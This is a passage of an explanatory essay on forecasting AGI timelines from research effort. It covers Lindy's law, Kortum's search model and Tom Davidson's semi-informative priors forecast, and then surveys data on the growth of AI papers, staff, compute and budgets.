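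After R researcher-years without success, the forecaster's distribution over p is still a gamma distribution, but with b + R in place of b. The average estimate of p falls from a/b to a/(b+R). It is as if the forecaster had already seen a successes in b researcher-years before the search began. With a = 1 and b equal to a million researcher-years, the estimate starts at one in a million. It falls to one in two million after a million researcher-years of failure, and to one in ten million after nine million.

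The idea has not become harder to find during this time. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, compares this to watching a radioactive atom of an unknown kind. The atom is as likely to decay in the next minute as it ever was, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be a stable kind. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) makes the same distinction between the real chance and the forecaster's estimate of it. An idea that everyone has missed for decades is therefore probably a hard one, even if researchers have not used up any easy ideas.

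### Lindy's law

When a = 1 and b is small compared with the effort already spent, the probability that the total effort needed will exceed c times the effort so far is about 1/c. There is an even chance that the search will take at least as much effort again, a one in three chance that the total will at least triple, and a one in ten chance that it will rise at least tenfold. This is Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where, according to a 1964 magazine anecdote, people used comedians' past exposure to predict how long their careers would last. Ord points out that the law can apply to accumulating quantities other than time, so it can be used for research effort.

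The result does not depend much on the gamma distribution. Ord gets the same long-run pattern by assuming that every value of p between zero and some maximum is equally likely. The pattern does require that p could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is certain that p is above some minimum, the pattern eventually fades, and further failure stops changing the forecast.

The choice of a matters more. With a = 0.5, the median remaining effort is three times the effort so far, and with a = 2 it is 0.41 times. Cotton-Barratt argues in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that a is hard to determine from theory, and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of solved problems. Such a sample leaves out problems that people have tried and failed to solve, so it would probably make new problems look too easy.

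Davidson distrusts Lindy's law because it assumes that the forecaster knew nothing beforehand. If a building has stood for a month, nobody should expect it to last only one more, because most buildings last for decades. The formula represents such knowledge with b. Big scientific ideas rarely arrive in the first few researcher-years of work, so b should not be tiny, and the median remaining effort is b + R instead of R. The difference is small if the search has already taken much more effort than people expected at the start.

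There is little empirical evidence for the law. Ord describes a test by the physicist Richard Gott, who predicted with 95 percent confidence that each of 44 Broadway plays would run for a further 1/39 to 39 times as long as it already had. All 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any play would, so the result is weak evidence about the median.

### Counting the same difficulty twice

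Lindy's law also leads back to Davidson's cumulative count. If the estimated chance of success per researcher-year is a/(b+R), then once R is much larger than b, a 1 percent rise in R has a chance of about 0.01a, so each further 1 percent rise is about equally likely to succeed. Cotton-Barratt similarly concludes that, before a search begins, the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows with the logarithm of the resources spent.

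Two separate arguments therefore support counting effort in percentages. Davidson's proof relies on ideas getting harder to find, while the gamma calculation relies only on uncertainty about a fixed difficulty. Both produce the same formula, with a in one taking the place of k/β in the other.

But Davidson uses both effects. He assumes that each 1 percent of extra effort has the same chance because ideas get harder, and then treats that chance as unknown, so that every failed 1 percent step lowers his estimate for the next one. Lindy's law then applies to the number of percentage steps instead of the amount of effort. Suppose cumulative effort has doubled ten times since the search began, and take a = 1 with a small b in every case:

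| What has the same unknown chance | What has to double for even odds of success | Required rise in cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher-year | Cumulative effort | 2-fold |
| Each absolute step in A | The level of technology | 1.15-fold if β = 0.2, 8-fold if β = 3 |
| Each percentage step in A | The number of doublings of effort | About 1,000-fold |

In a steadily growing field, a 2-fold rise takes one doubling time, while ten more doublings take as long as the whole search so far. The choice of linking assumption can therefore matter far more than the choice of β. Davidson's approach is consistent if this particular discovery gets harder as the field advances, at an unknown rate. If the discovery stays equally hard, his method makes the forecast too pessimistic.

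Davidson replies that counting single researcher-years leads to absurd forecasts. In a field that grows by 11 percent a year, the chance of success in the coming year under Lindy's law is about 10 percent (1 − 1/1.11), because total effort is about to rise by 11 percent. The chance is still 10 percent after a thousand years of failure, which he finds unreasonable. But the forecast sounds absurd largely because the growth is impossible. A thousand years of it would multiply the amount of research by about 10^45, and in each of those years researchers would try 11 percent as many new things as everyone before them combined.

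His other objection is that counting researcher-years makes success much more likely after, say, 50 years than after 30 or 70, which seems too precise for something so uncertain. With a = 1 and 11 percent growth, the middle 80 percent of the forecast covers about 42 years. A forecaster who finds that too narrow can widen the forecast by lowering a. The objection therefore applies as much to how well p is assumed to be known as to counting researcher-years.

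### Kortum's search model

The idea production function doesn't specify how ideas get harder to find, which determines whether a discovery gets harder to reach as a field advances. American research employment had grown without raising productivity growth, as Jones had pointed out, or the number of patents. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum explained this with a model in which researchers search at random for better techniques.

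Each idea in the model is like a ticket drawn from an urn, with a number giving the quality of the technique. A new idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The urn never changes, so later researchers draw from the same range of ideas as earlier ones. Kortum (1994) worked out the consequences in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*.

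The tenth draw has a 1/10 chance of being the best so far, since each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, and the thousandth has a 1/1,000 chance. For any continuous range of qualities in the urn, the expected number of records after n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. The first thousand draws produce about 7.5 records, and the next 999,000 only about seven more. Each doubling of cumulative research brings the same number of patents, so a field has to keep growing to produce patents at a steady rate.

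For productivity to grow steadily, each record also has to improve on the previous one by the same percentage on average. Kortum proves that this requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw beats quality q is a power of q. If that chance is q^(−β), where β is the fishing-out parameter, the average quality of the best techniques across many products grows in proportion to R^(1/β). The idea production function has the same solution, so β measures how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises. With β = 3, an idea twice as good is eight times as rare, while with β = 0.2 it is only 13 percent less likely. The econometric estimates Kortum cites imply a β above 10, but on those figures industrial research explains only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

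Suppose that the missing breakthrough is any idea above a fixed quality z, one good enough to take AI methods to general intelligence. Each draw exceeds z with probability z^(−β), regardless of how many draws came before. If one idea in a million is good enough, the thousandth draw and the millionth each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, although the millionth is a thousand times less likely than the thousandth to be a record. Kortum uses this fact to calculate how long a patent stays profitable before a better idea replaces it. The chance of replacement at any moment depends on the patent's quality and the amount of research being done then, but not on the amount done before.

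In Kortum's model, ideas get harder to find in the sense that Bloom and colleagues measured, yet the chance per researcher-year of one particular breakthrough never falls. Records become rarer, but each is more likely to be the breakthrough, and the two effects cancel. The equal-percentage assumption is false in this model because later percentage gains are more likely to contain the breakthrough. The equal-step assumption is true on average only if β = 1. The right description is a constant chance per researcher-year, with a gamma distribution or something similar to represent uncertainty about how good an idea must be to count as the breakthrough.

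### Which picture fits an unknown insight

Two simplifications in Kortum's urn model matter for AI. Past discoveries do not help researchers find new ones, and researchers never learn where to look. Kortum left such spillovers out to keep the model simple and suggested that a later version could let each success improve the urn. AI researchers now have faster chips and better software than their predecessors, as well as AI systems that write code. If these tools raise the quality of the average attempt, the chance of a discovery per researcher-year rises over time.

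Patent data give some support for this. If the urn doesn't change, patents per researcher should fall as research accumulates. They did in the data Kortum used, but Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar have risen since 1977. Either the urn has been improving or patents have become easier to get for other reasons.

The chance of a breakthrough also rises over time if it has prerequisites. Suppose it requires two ideas in sequence, and each has a chance p of being found per researcher-year. The chance of completing the pair starts at zero, since nobody can find the second idea before the first, and climbs toward p as the first becomes more likely to have been found. Davidson simulated a version with ten steps, set to give the same chance of success over a century as a single-step model. Its annual chance was lower for about 50 years and higher after that. After those first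 decades, the two models agreed within a factor of two, because the forecaster does not know how many steps remain. The ten-step model fits Tsvi's view that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, unless one believes that most of them are still missing, in which case the chance stays low for much longer than in Davidson's simulation.

The threshold assumption fits best if AI methods only need to become, say, a thousand times more efficient at learning from data, with no single insight missing. The discovery is then the last of many improvements, and β matters directly because it determines how much effort the remaining improvements take.

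Researchers may also have been looking in the wrong place. In the model of *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an approach may be valid or not, and even a valid one succeeds slowly if the problem is hard, so failure could mean a bad approach or a hard problem. People who know how hard the problem is never return to an approach they have abandoned, but people who don't know sometimes should. If their second approach also fails, the problem is probably hard, so the first failure was weaker evidence against the first approach than it seemed. The calculations with a single p don't account for this. If most past effort went into an approach that could never have worked, its failure is weak evidence of how hard the missing idea is to find by another route.

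The growth data are consistent with both pictures. Kortum's urn would produce a β of 3 for the American economy with a constant chance per researcher-year, but so would a field in which every major idea became harder to reach as the field advanced. Better evidence would be a record of goals that people named in advance, showing how much effort each one took and which are still unmet. Davidson suggests collecting such figures for ambitious research projects. But if the chance per researcher-year is constant for each goal and differs between goals, researchers should reach the easy ones early and the success rate among the rest should decline, just as it would if ideas were becoming harder to reach. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to group goals by difficulty before anyone had reached them.

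## Tom Davidson's forecast from researcher-years and compute

Davidson published his forecast in March 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. It was the first full attempt to turn a count of research effort into a probability of AGI by a given year. Some of its inputs are now badly out of date, but the method shows what such a forecast needs and which assumptions most affect the result.

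Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began at a conference at Dartmouth College. Once a year this person learns how much research and computing power has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036, and his central estimate was 8 percent. His definition of AGI also requires that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work.

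### The update rule

The framework has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the chance of success. The start date determines which failures count, and the trial definition sets what one trial is, such as a calendar year.

Write γ for the inverse of the first-trial probability, α for the number of virtual successes and n for the number of failed trials so far. The chance that the next trial succeeds is

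1/(γ + n/α)

This is the earlier formula a/(b+R) in a version for separate trials, with α in place of a and αγ in place of b.

Davidson's preferred values for calendar years are γ = 300 and α = 1, with a start in 1956. That makes 64 failed trials by 2020, so the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. Sixty-four years of failure have lowered the annual chance by less than a fifth. The probability of failing in all of the next sixteen years is

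363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

which leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Because nearly everything cancels, the chance of success within the next m trials when α = 1 is simply

m/(γ − 1 + n + m)

Failures reduce the estimated chance of success more when α is low. If the initial chance is 1 in 100, fifty failures reduce it to 1 in 600 with α = 0.1, to 1 in 150 with α = 1 and to 1 in 105 with α = 10. Davidson thinks the reduction is too large with α = 0.1, because fifty failures are not very surprising when the chance of success is 1 in 100, and too small with α = 10. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, α has little effect on the calendar-year forecast, which is 3.6 percent with α = 0.5.

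The start date also matters little unless it is very early. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, gives 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.2 percent if every year counts equally. Because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, Davidson also tries weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3 percent.

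### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The simplest way to choose a first-trial probability is to assume complete ignorance and set it at one half, as in the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Davidson thinks the resulting forecasts are too high because they ignore what everyone knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. The rule would have given the founders of AI a 50 percent chance of reaching AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Even after 64 years of failure, it gives a 20 percent chance by 2036.

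He looked for a better number in four comparisons:

| Comparison | First-trial probability for one year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
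| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson's most trusted comparison is a list of eleven successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious estimate allows only a 25 percent chance of success in a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. He uses the technologies of 2020 to check that his estimates aren't too optimistic. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative, a high chance for each would imply several successes every decade, which he does not expect.

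Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A first-trial probability of 1 in 100 raises the calendar-year forecast to 8.9 percent, while 1 in 1,000 lowers it to 1.5 percent. No other input affects that version as much. In its explainer on the forecast, Epoch AI mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4 percent, apparently confusing it with the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would make the chance of AGI by 2036 about 15 percent.

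### Converting years into researcher-years

In the researcher-year version, Davidson uses the idea production function to define a trial as a 1 percent rise in cumulative researcher-years. He set the chance per trial by converting his calendar-year figure, though he could have collected data on how many researcher-years ambitious projects took.

The conversion depends on how fast research fields usually grow. Davidson takes 4.3 percent a year as typical, the average growth in effective research effort that Bloom and colleagues found for the United States between 1930 and 2014. A year in which cumulative effort grows by 4.3 percent therefore counts as one ordinary year of trying. He assumes 11 percent growth for AI, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown at about that rate for twenty years, so one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years (ln 1.11 / ln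 1.043).

On this scale, AI had about 159 failed trials by 2020 and will have about 40 more by 2036, compared with 64 and 16 when each calendar year counts as one trial. The chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8 percent. Davidson's more exact calculation gives 7.9 percent, nearly double the calendar-year figure.

He repeated the calculation for other growth rates, always with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 per ordinary year:

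| Growth of AI research per year | AGI by 2036 if typical growth is 4.3% | AGI by 2036 if typical growth is 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

Raising growth sevenfold, from 3 percent to 21 percent, multiplies the forecast by only about 3.5. The increase is this small because each row assumes the same growth rate before and after 2020, so faster growth also means more past failures. At 3 percent growth there are about 45 failed trials and 11 to come, and at 21 percent there are about 290 and 72. If the extra opportunities came without the extra failures, the forecast would be about 17 percent instead of 11.

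With α = 1, the chance also cannot exceed 20 percent at any constant growth rate, because only sixteen of the eighty years between 1956 and 2036 come after 2020. A forecaster can only go higher by assuming that growth speeds up, by starting the count later or by giving past failures less weight.

The forecast depends on how AI's growth compares with that of other research, so the choice of 4.3 percent matters as much as the 11 percent. A few large, slow-growing fields can hold down the national average while most fields grow faster. Davidson therefore also tried 8.6 percent, near the top of the range for individual fields, which lowers the central figure to 5.1 percent. If the successful projects on his list came from young, fast-growing fields, the higher rate is the fairer comparison. The 4.3 and 11 percent rates also measure different things, since Bloom and colleagues divided research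 spending by wages while the AI figure is based on the number of papers. Other evidence on the number of AI researchers gave him growth rates from 3 to 21 percent.

### Counting computing power instead

In the compute version, a trial is a 1 percent rise in the largest amount of computing power ever used to train an AI system. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computing power used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and predict. His count starts with the computing power one dollar would buy in 1956. The price of computation then fell about a hundred-billion-fold by 2020, when OpenAI spent roughly $4.6 million to train its language model GPT-3.

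To convert researcher-years into compute, Davidson estimated how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of cumulative researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Cumulative researcher-years doubled about once in the same period if they grew by 11 percent a year, so Davidson treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

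If efficiency doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative effort, then β = 0.2 in the idea production function without crowding. This fishing-out parameter cancels out of the researcher-year version, but it affects the forecast here. If one doubling of research were worth one doubling of compute (β = 1), each increase in compute would count for more, and the forecast would rise from 7 percent to 13 percent, assuming that the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million. If it were worth ten doublings (β = 0.1), the forecast would fall to 4.4 percent.

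Davidson also tried to calibrate this version with biology. In one variant, he assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, his estimate of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. Another variant puts the 50 percent chance at 10^41 operations, the estimated total performed by all nervous systems over evolution, and starts counting only at 10^21, about two weeks of activity in one brain. A last variant spreads 80 percent of the probability evenly over the tenfold increases from 10^21 to 10^41.

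| Method | Largest run by 2036 costs $100 million | Largest run by 2036 costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling of research equals five of compute | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance by 10^24 operations | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance by 10^41 operations, counting from 10^21 | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread from 10^21 to 10^41 operations | 15% | 29% |

Strangely, assuming that AGI needs far more computation raises the forecast probability that it arrives by 2036. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a count that begins at 10^21 includes only two and a half tenfold increases in computation that failed to produce AGI, while the 10^24 variant counts from 1956 and includes more than seventeen. The higher forecasts therefore come more from the late start than from biological evidence. Davidson weights the four methods equally, averages over the two spending levels and gets 15 percent.

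### The overall estimate

Davidson combined the versions by giving initial weights of 30 percent each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then updated the weights because AGI had not been built by 2020, which reduced the weight of versions that had implied AGI was likely by then.

The possibility that AGI is impossible shows how this adjustment works. Suppose a forecaster gives it 20 percent, and gives the other 80 percent to the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. That version gave a 61 percent chance of no AGI by 2020, while impossibility made it certain. The weight on impossibility rises to

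0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 0.29

and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.9 to 6.3 percent. More initial optimism can even lower the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 10, the weight on impossibility reaches 67 percent and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 5.9 percent.

The combined central estimate of the chance of AGI is about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Pessimistic choices for all the inputs give 1 percent by 2036, and optimistic ones give 18 percent. In Epoch AI's summary of the central forecast, the chance reaches 10 percent around 2044 and passes 50 percent only after 2100.

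Davidson concludes that decades of failure are a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely to come soon. Anyone whose forecast is below about 5 percent must hold it mainly because they believed, before the search began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This follows from the update rule, in which failures lower the forecast only slightly when nobody expected early success.

He also noted that people who looked at the AI systems of 2020 might rule out AGI for the next five years. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0 to 4.6 percent, because there is less time left and more failures to count. Since 2025 has now passed, his original inputs give the lower figure, unless one thinks AGI has already arrived.

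### When several insights are missing

AGI may need several separate breakthroughs, rather than the single success assumed so far. Davidson models this by giving each breakthrough its own first-trial probability and its own record of failure, and by assuming the breakthroughs are independent. The chance of AGI is then the product of the chances of the breakthroughs still missing.

To show how strong the effect is, he uses Laplace's very optimistic first-trial probability of one half for each insight and assumes that researchers have sought all of them since 1956:

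| Independent insights still missing in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

The important result is the fall in probability along each row. If three insights are missing, AGI by 2036 is very unlikely even if each is fairly easy, although there is still a reasonable chance of AGI over a century. The 20 percent for a single missing insight is not Davidson's forecast, because it depends on a first-trial probability he rejects.

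The forecast also depends heavily on whether the forecaster knows how many insights are missing. Suppose AGI needs two, each with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, which gives roughly the same 25 percent chance of AGI within a century as the single-step version. If nobody knows whether one or both are missing, Davidson puts the chance by 2036 at 5.4 percent, slightly above the single-step figure of 4.2 percent. The same formula gives 8.9 percent if exactly one is missing and 0.8 percent if both are. Someone who believes present methods lack one idea should therefore give AGI by 2036 a higher chance than someone with no opinion, and someone who believes they lack two should give it a much lower chance.

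These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that each insight is found independently of the others. If AGI needed a thousand insights and researchers had found 997 of them, the model would still give only a 0.8 percent chance of finding the last three under Laplace's prior, as though the 997 successes were no evidence about the rest. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive. It also rules out a single discovery that fixes several shortcomings at once, the point on which Tsvi and the colleague who expects AGI soon disagreed.

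The model also assumes that the search for every insight began in 1956. Researchers may have noticed some of the gaps only recently, in which case far fewer years of failure count against finding the missing insights. If three insights are missing and each has a first-trial probability of 1 in 60, the chance of finding all three in sixteen years is about 0.15 percent after 64 years of failed searching, but 0.8 percent after five years. Davidson mentions that some searches may have started later but doesn't model it.

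### The inputs since 2020

Davidson's central case assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 billion by 2036. He treated $100 million as a conservative figure for that year, because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. It proved very conservative, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By 2025, outside estimates put the most expensive runs at around half a billion dollars, about half the central case's figure for 2036.

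Correcting the spending figure has a modest effect on the forecast. If five doublings of compute count as much as one doubling of research, the forecast is 7 percent when the largest training run costs $100 million, about 9 percent at $1 billion and 13 percent at $100 billion. The effect is modest because a thousandfold increase in spending adds only ten doublings, while training compute doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, by Davidson's figures.

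The 11 percent growth in researchers is harder to check because people, papers and spending have grown at different rates. But an error here would have a limited effect, because cumulative effort includes all the earlier work and its growth rate takes several years to catch up. If growth in researchers had jumped from 11 to 21 percent in 2020 and stayed there, the researcher-year forecast would rise from 7.9 to about 11 percent.

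The framework's omissions may matter more than these errors. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year version puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6 percent, down from 4.2 percent in 2020. The figure would be the same if AI had made no progress in those six years, because the person in isolation learns only that AGI has not arrived. Davidson accepts that for some people, the most important evidence may be how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there. He meant his estimate as a starting point for them to adjust.

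### Objections to the first-trial probability

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer called the framework "useless", arguing that a "first trial" at building AGI is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson's report answers part of this objection well. The trials are a convenience, and a forecaster can instead estimate directly how much total effort AGI might take. Davidson chose the first-trial probability by considering long periods, such as the chance of success within a century, and using month-long trials instead of year-long ones would not change the result. But a forecaster still has to choose the chance for the century, and Davidson bases his 25 percent on the four comparisons he calls weak.

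Hindsight may also have biased the number. Anyone choosing it in 2021 knew that 64 years of work had not produced AGI, and may have picked a low value partly for that reason. If so, counting those years again as 64 failures would make the forecast too pessimistic. AI's founders were optimistic in 1956, which suggests that they would have chosen a higher number, though they had little experience to base it on.

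Another worry is that the method would assign a sizable probability to almost anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different for the stone because no serious scientific field is trying to make it, people failed to find it for centuries, few people work on it now and it is probably impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. This reply is convincing for alchemy but less so for other ambitious technologies that scientists are pursuing, and he admits that his check against predicting too many of them is imprecise.

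The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report before publication. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), he contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose "key assumptions are scattered throughout". The published report opens with a summary of the four inputs and their effects, which makes it easier to see how much the forecast depends on the first-trial probability. But the conversions to researcher-years and compute add further assumptions, which appear much later in the report.

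The method's forecasts may also depend too little on the target. If the target were a chess program at grandmaster level, or superintelligence, the forecast should change a lot. Davidson answers that a different target calls for different comparisons and so a different first-trial probability, but he concedes that his judgments might not reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. This is a problem for applying his numbers to a missing breakthrough. If AGI needs the breakthrough, the breakthrough must come first, so its chance by any given year must be at least as high as AGI's. His comparisons mostly concern finished technologies and include the years of engineering that followed the central idea, so they don't show how much higher the chance for the idea alone should be.

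## How fast AI research effort has grown

Davidson's figure of 11 percent a year for the growth of AI research came mainly from counting peer-reviewed papers. In newer data, the growth ranges from 6 to 300 percent a year, depending on whether the forecaster counts papers, employees, dollars or chips. None of these series measures research effort directly, and they differ partly because they cover different people and years.

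### Papers and their authors

The number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on the field. That is an average increase of 8.8 percent a year (2.53^(1/11) ≈ 1.088). In 2024 the number rose by only 6.3 percent.

The count covers English-language publications in computer science, and software picks out the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. A paper about training a standard network on hospital X-rays counts as much as one that introduces a new kind of network. The count also misses research that companies don't publish, which is now a large part of the field. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. The developers of 80 of these models did not release their training code. If companies publish a smaller share of their research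 than they did in 2013, the paper count understates the growth.

Counting researchers would be better than counting papers. Stanford HAI lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and the 21 countries on its list add up to about 523,000. The list leaves out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country, and a total for one year doesn't show how fast the field has grown. Conference attendance records cover more years, and about 101,000 people attended the main conferences in 2025. But attendance jumps when a conference moves online, as it did in 2021 at ICML, one of the largest.

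AI patents have grown much faster than papers, from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, or 29 percent a year. But patents measure results rather than effort, and China accounts for 74 percent of the 2024 total, so the growth partly reflects the practices of Chinese inventors and China's patent office. Patent growth has also slowed, to 8.2 percent in 2024.

### Staff at the leading companies

The companies that build the most capable models have grown far faster than the field as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that these companies' total staff doubled or tripled every year between 2023 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a lower figure of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's past staff growth. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during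 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

These figures come from Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, which draws on press reports and company statements. They count permanent full-time employees in all roles, but not part-time contractors who prepare training data. Google's figure covers only its main AI division, whereas OpenAI's includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside that division.

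Many of the new hires are not researchers. OpenAI expanded its staff in 2026 while pushing to sell its products to businesses, and Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the largest category of job openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 2,000 while its number of researchers rises from 600 to 900, its total staff doubles but its research staff grows by only half.

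Staff counts also rise when a company hires people who already work in the field. When a university researcher moves to Anthropic, Anthropic grows but the field does not. OpenAI's planned 8,000 employees would equal less than 2 percent of the 523,000 authors and inventors on Stanford HAI's list, so the leading companies could keep doubling their staff for several years by recruiting from the rest of the field.

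### Computing power and budgets

Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, rather than for the final training of a product or answering users' questions. It probably makes up most research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. No company publishes yearly figures for experimental compute, so forecasters have to use broader totals.

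One such total, the computing capacity of the world's AI chips, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold. The lower figure may reflect a slowdown or a difference in method, since Epoch AI measures capacity in low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic. The world total is a loose guide to frontier research because, as Epoch AI has argued, most of the chips probably serve other purposes.

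Company budgets measure research effort more directly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

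These budgets include the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on research and development compute. If serving customers takes a rising share, research spending grows more slowly than the total. For example, if a company triples its compute spending while the research share falls from 60 to 40 percent, its research compute spending only doubles.

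Falling computing prices have the opposite effect. By 2024 a given amount of computation on graphics chips cost about 0.2 percent of its 2006 price, a fall of 29 percent a year. At that rate a fixed budget buys about 40 percent more computing every year, and a budget that triples in a year buys about 4.2 times as much.

Figures over time for total research and development spending, including salaries, would resolve many of these objections. Cunningham and colleagues found none and list them among the data that AI companies should publish.

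| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8 years | Stanford HAI |
| AI papers, latest year | 2023–2024 | 6.3% | 11 years | Stanford HAI |
| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 29% | 2.8 years | Stanford HAI |
| OpenAI staff | To 2025 | 60% | 18 months | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2023–2025 | 100–200% | 8–12 months | Cunningham and colleagues |
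| World AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 230% | 7 months | Stanford HAI |
| World AI computing capacity, latest year | To late 2026 | 160% | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI compute spending | To 2026 | 200% | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic compute spending | 2023–2026 | 300% | 6 months | Epoch AI |

The slow series cover the whole field over a decade or more, while the fast ones cover a few companies or a few years. The number of researchers cannot grow at the fast rates for long. A company with 8,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 648,000 after four years, more than all the AI authors and inventors on Stanford HAI's list. A growth rate near 9 percent has the most direct support for the number of people doing AI research worldwide, though it is probably too low because it leaves out unpublished work. A rate of 160 percent or more is easier to defend for computing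 power.

### How much of the search is recent

Models based on cumulative effort need to know how much work researchers have already done. A useful dividing line is 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer. Suppose that research has grown at a steady rate g since the field began, and that the count runs to the end of 2026. The ten years from 2017 then account for about

1 − 1/(1 + g)^10

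of all the researcher-years worked so far. The formula treats the field as having always existed, but starting in 1956 instead changes the results by less than one percentage point.

At 9 percent annual growth, close to the rate for papers, (1.09)^10 is 2.37, so 1 − 1/2.37, or 58 percent, of all AI research has been done since 2017. At 21 percent, the top of the range Davidson considered, (1.21)^10 is 6.73 and the share is 85 percent. Even at the slower rate, researchers have done more work on AI since the transformer than in the six decades before it.

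Growth may also have sped up. If the field's yearly effort grew by 9 percent a year until it reached one unit in 2016, its total by the end of that year was 1.09/0.09, or about 12 units. Ten more years at 21 percent growth would add 33 units (1.21 × 5.73/0.21), so 33/45, or 73 percent, of all the effort would have come since the start of 2017.

Computing power use is far more concentrated in recent years than researchers' time is. If the amount in use grows 3.3-fold a year, the latest year accounts for about 70 percent of all the computing to date (1 − 1/3.3), and the latest two years for 91 percent. A forecaster who measures the search in computing power rather than researcher-years will therefore see it as barely begun instead of as a long effort with a busy last decade.

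### Weighting by spending

Most AI research needs both people and computers, so a forecaster has to turn several growth rates into one. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of research spending:

g_S = s_L g_L + s_E g_E + s_K g_K

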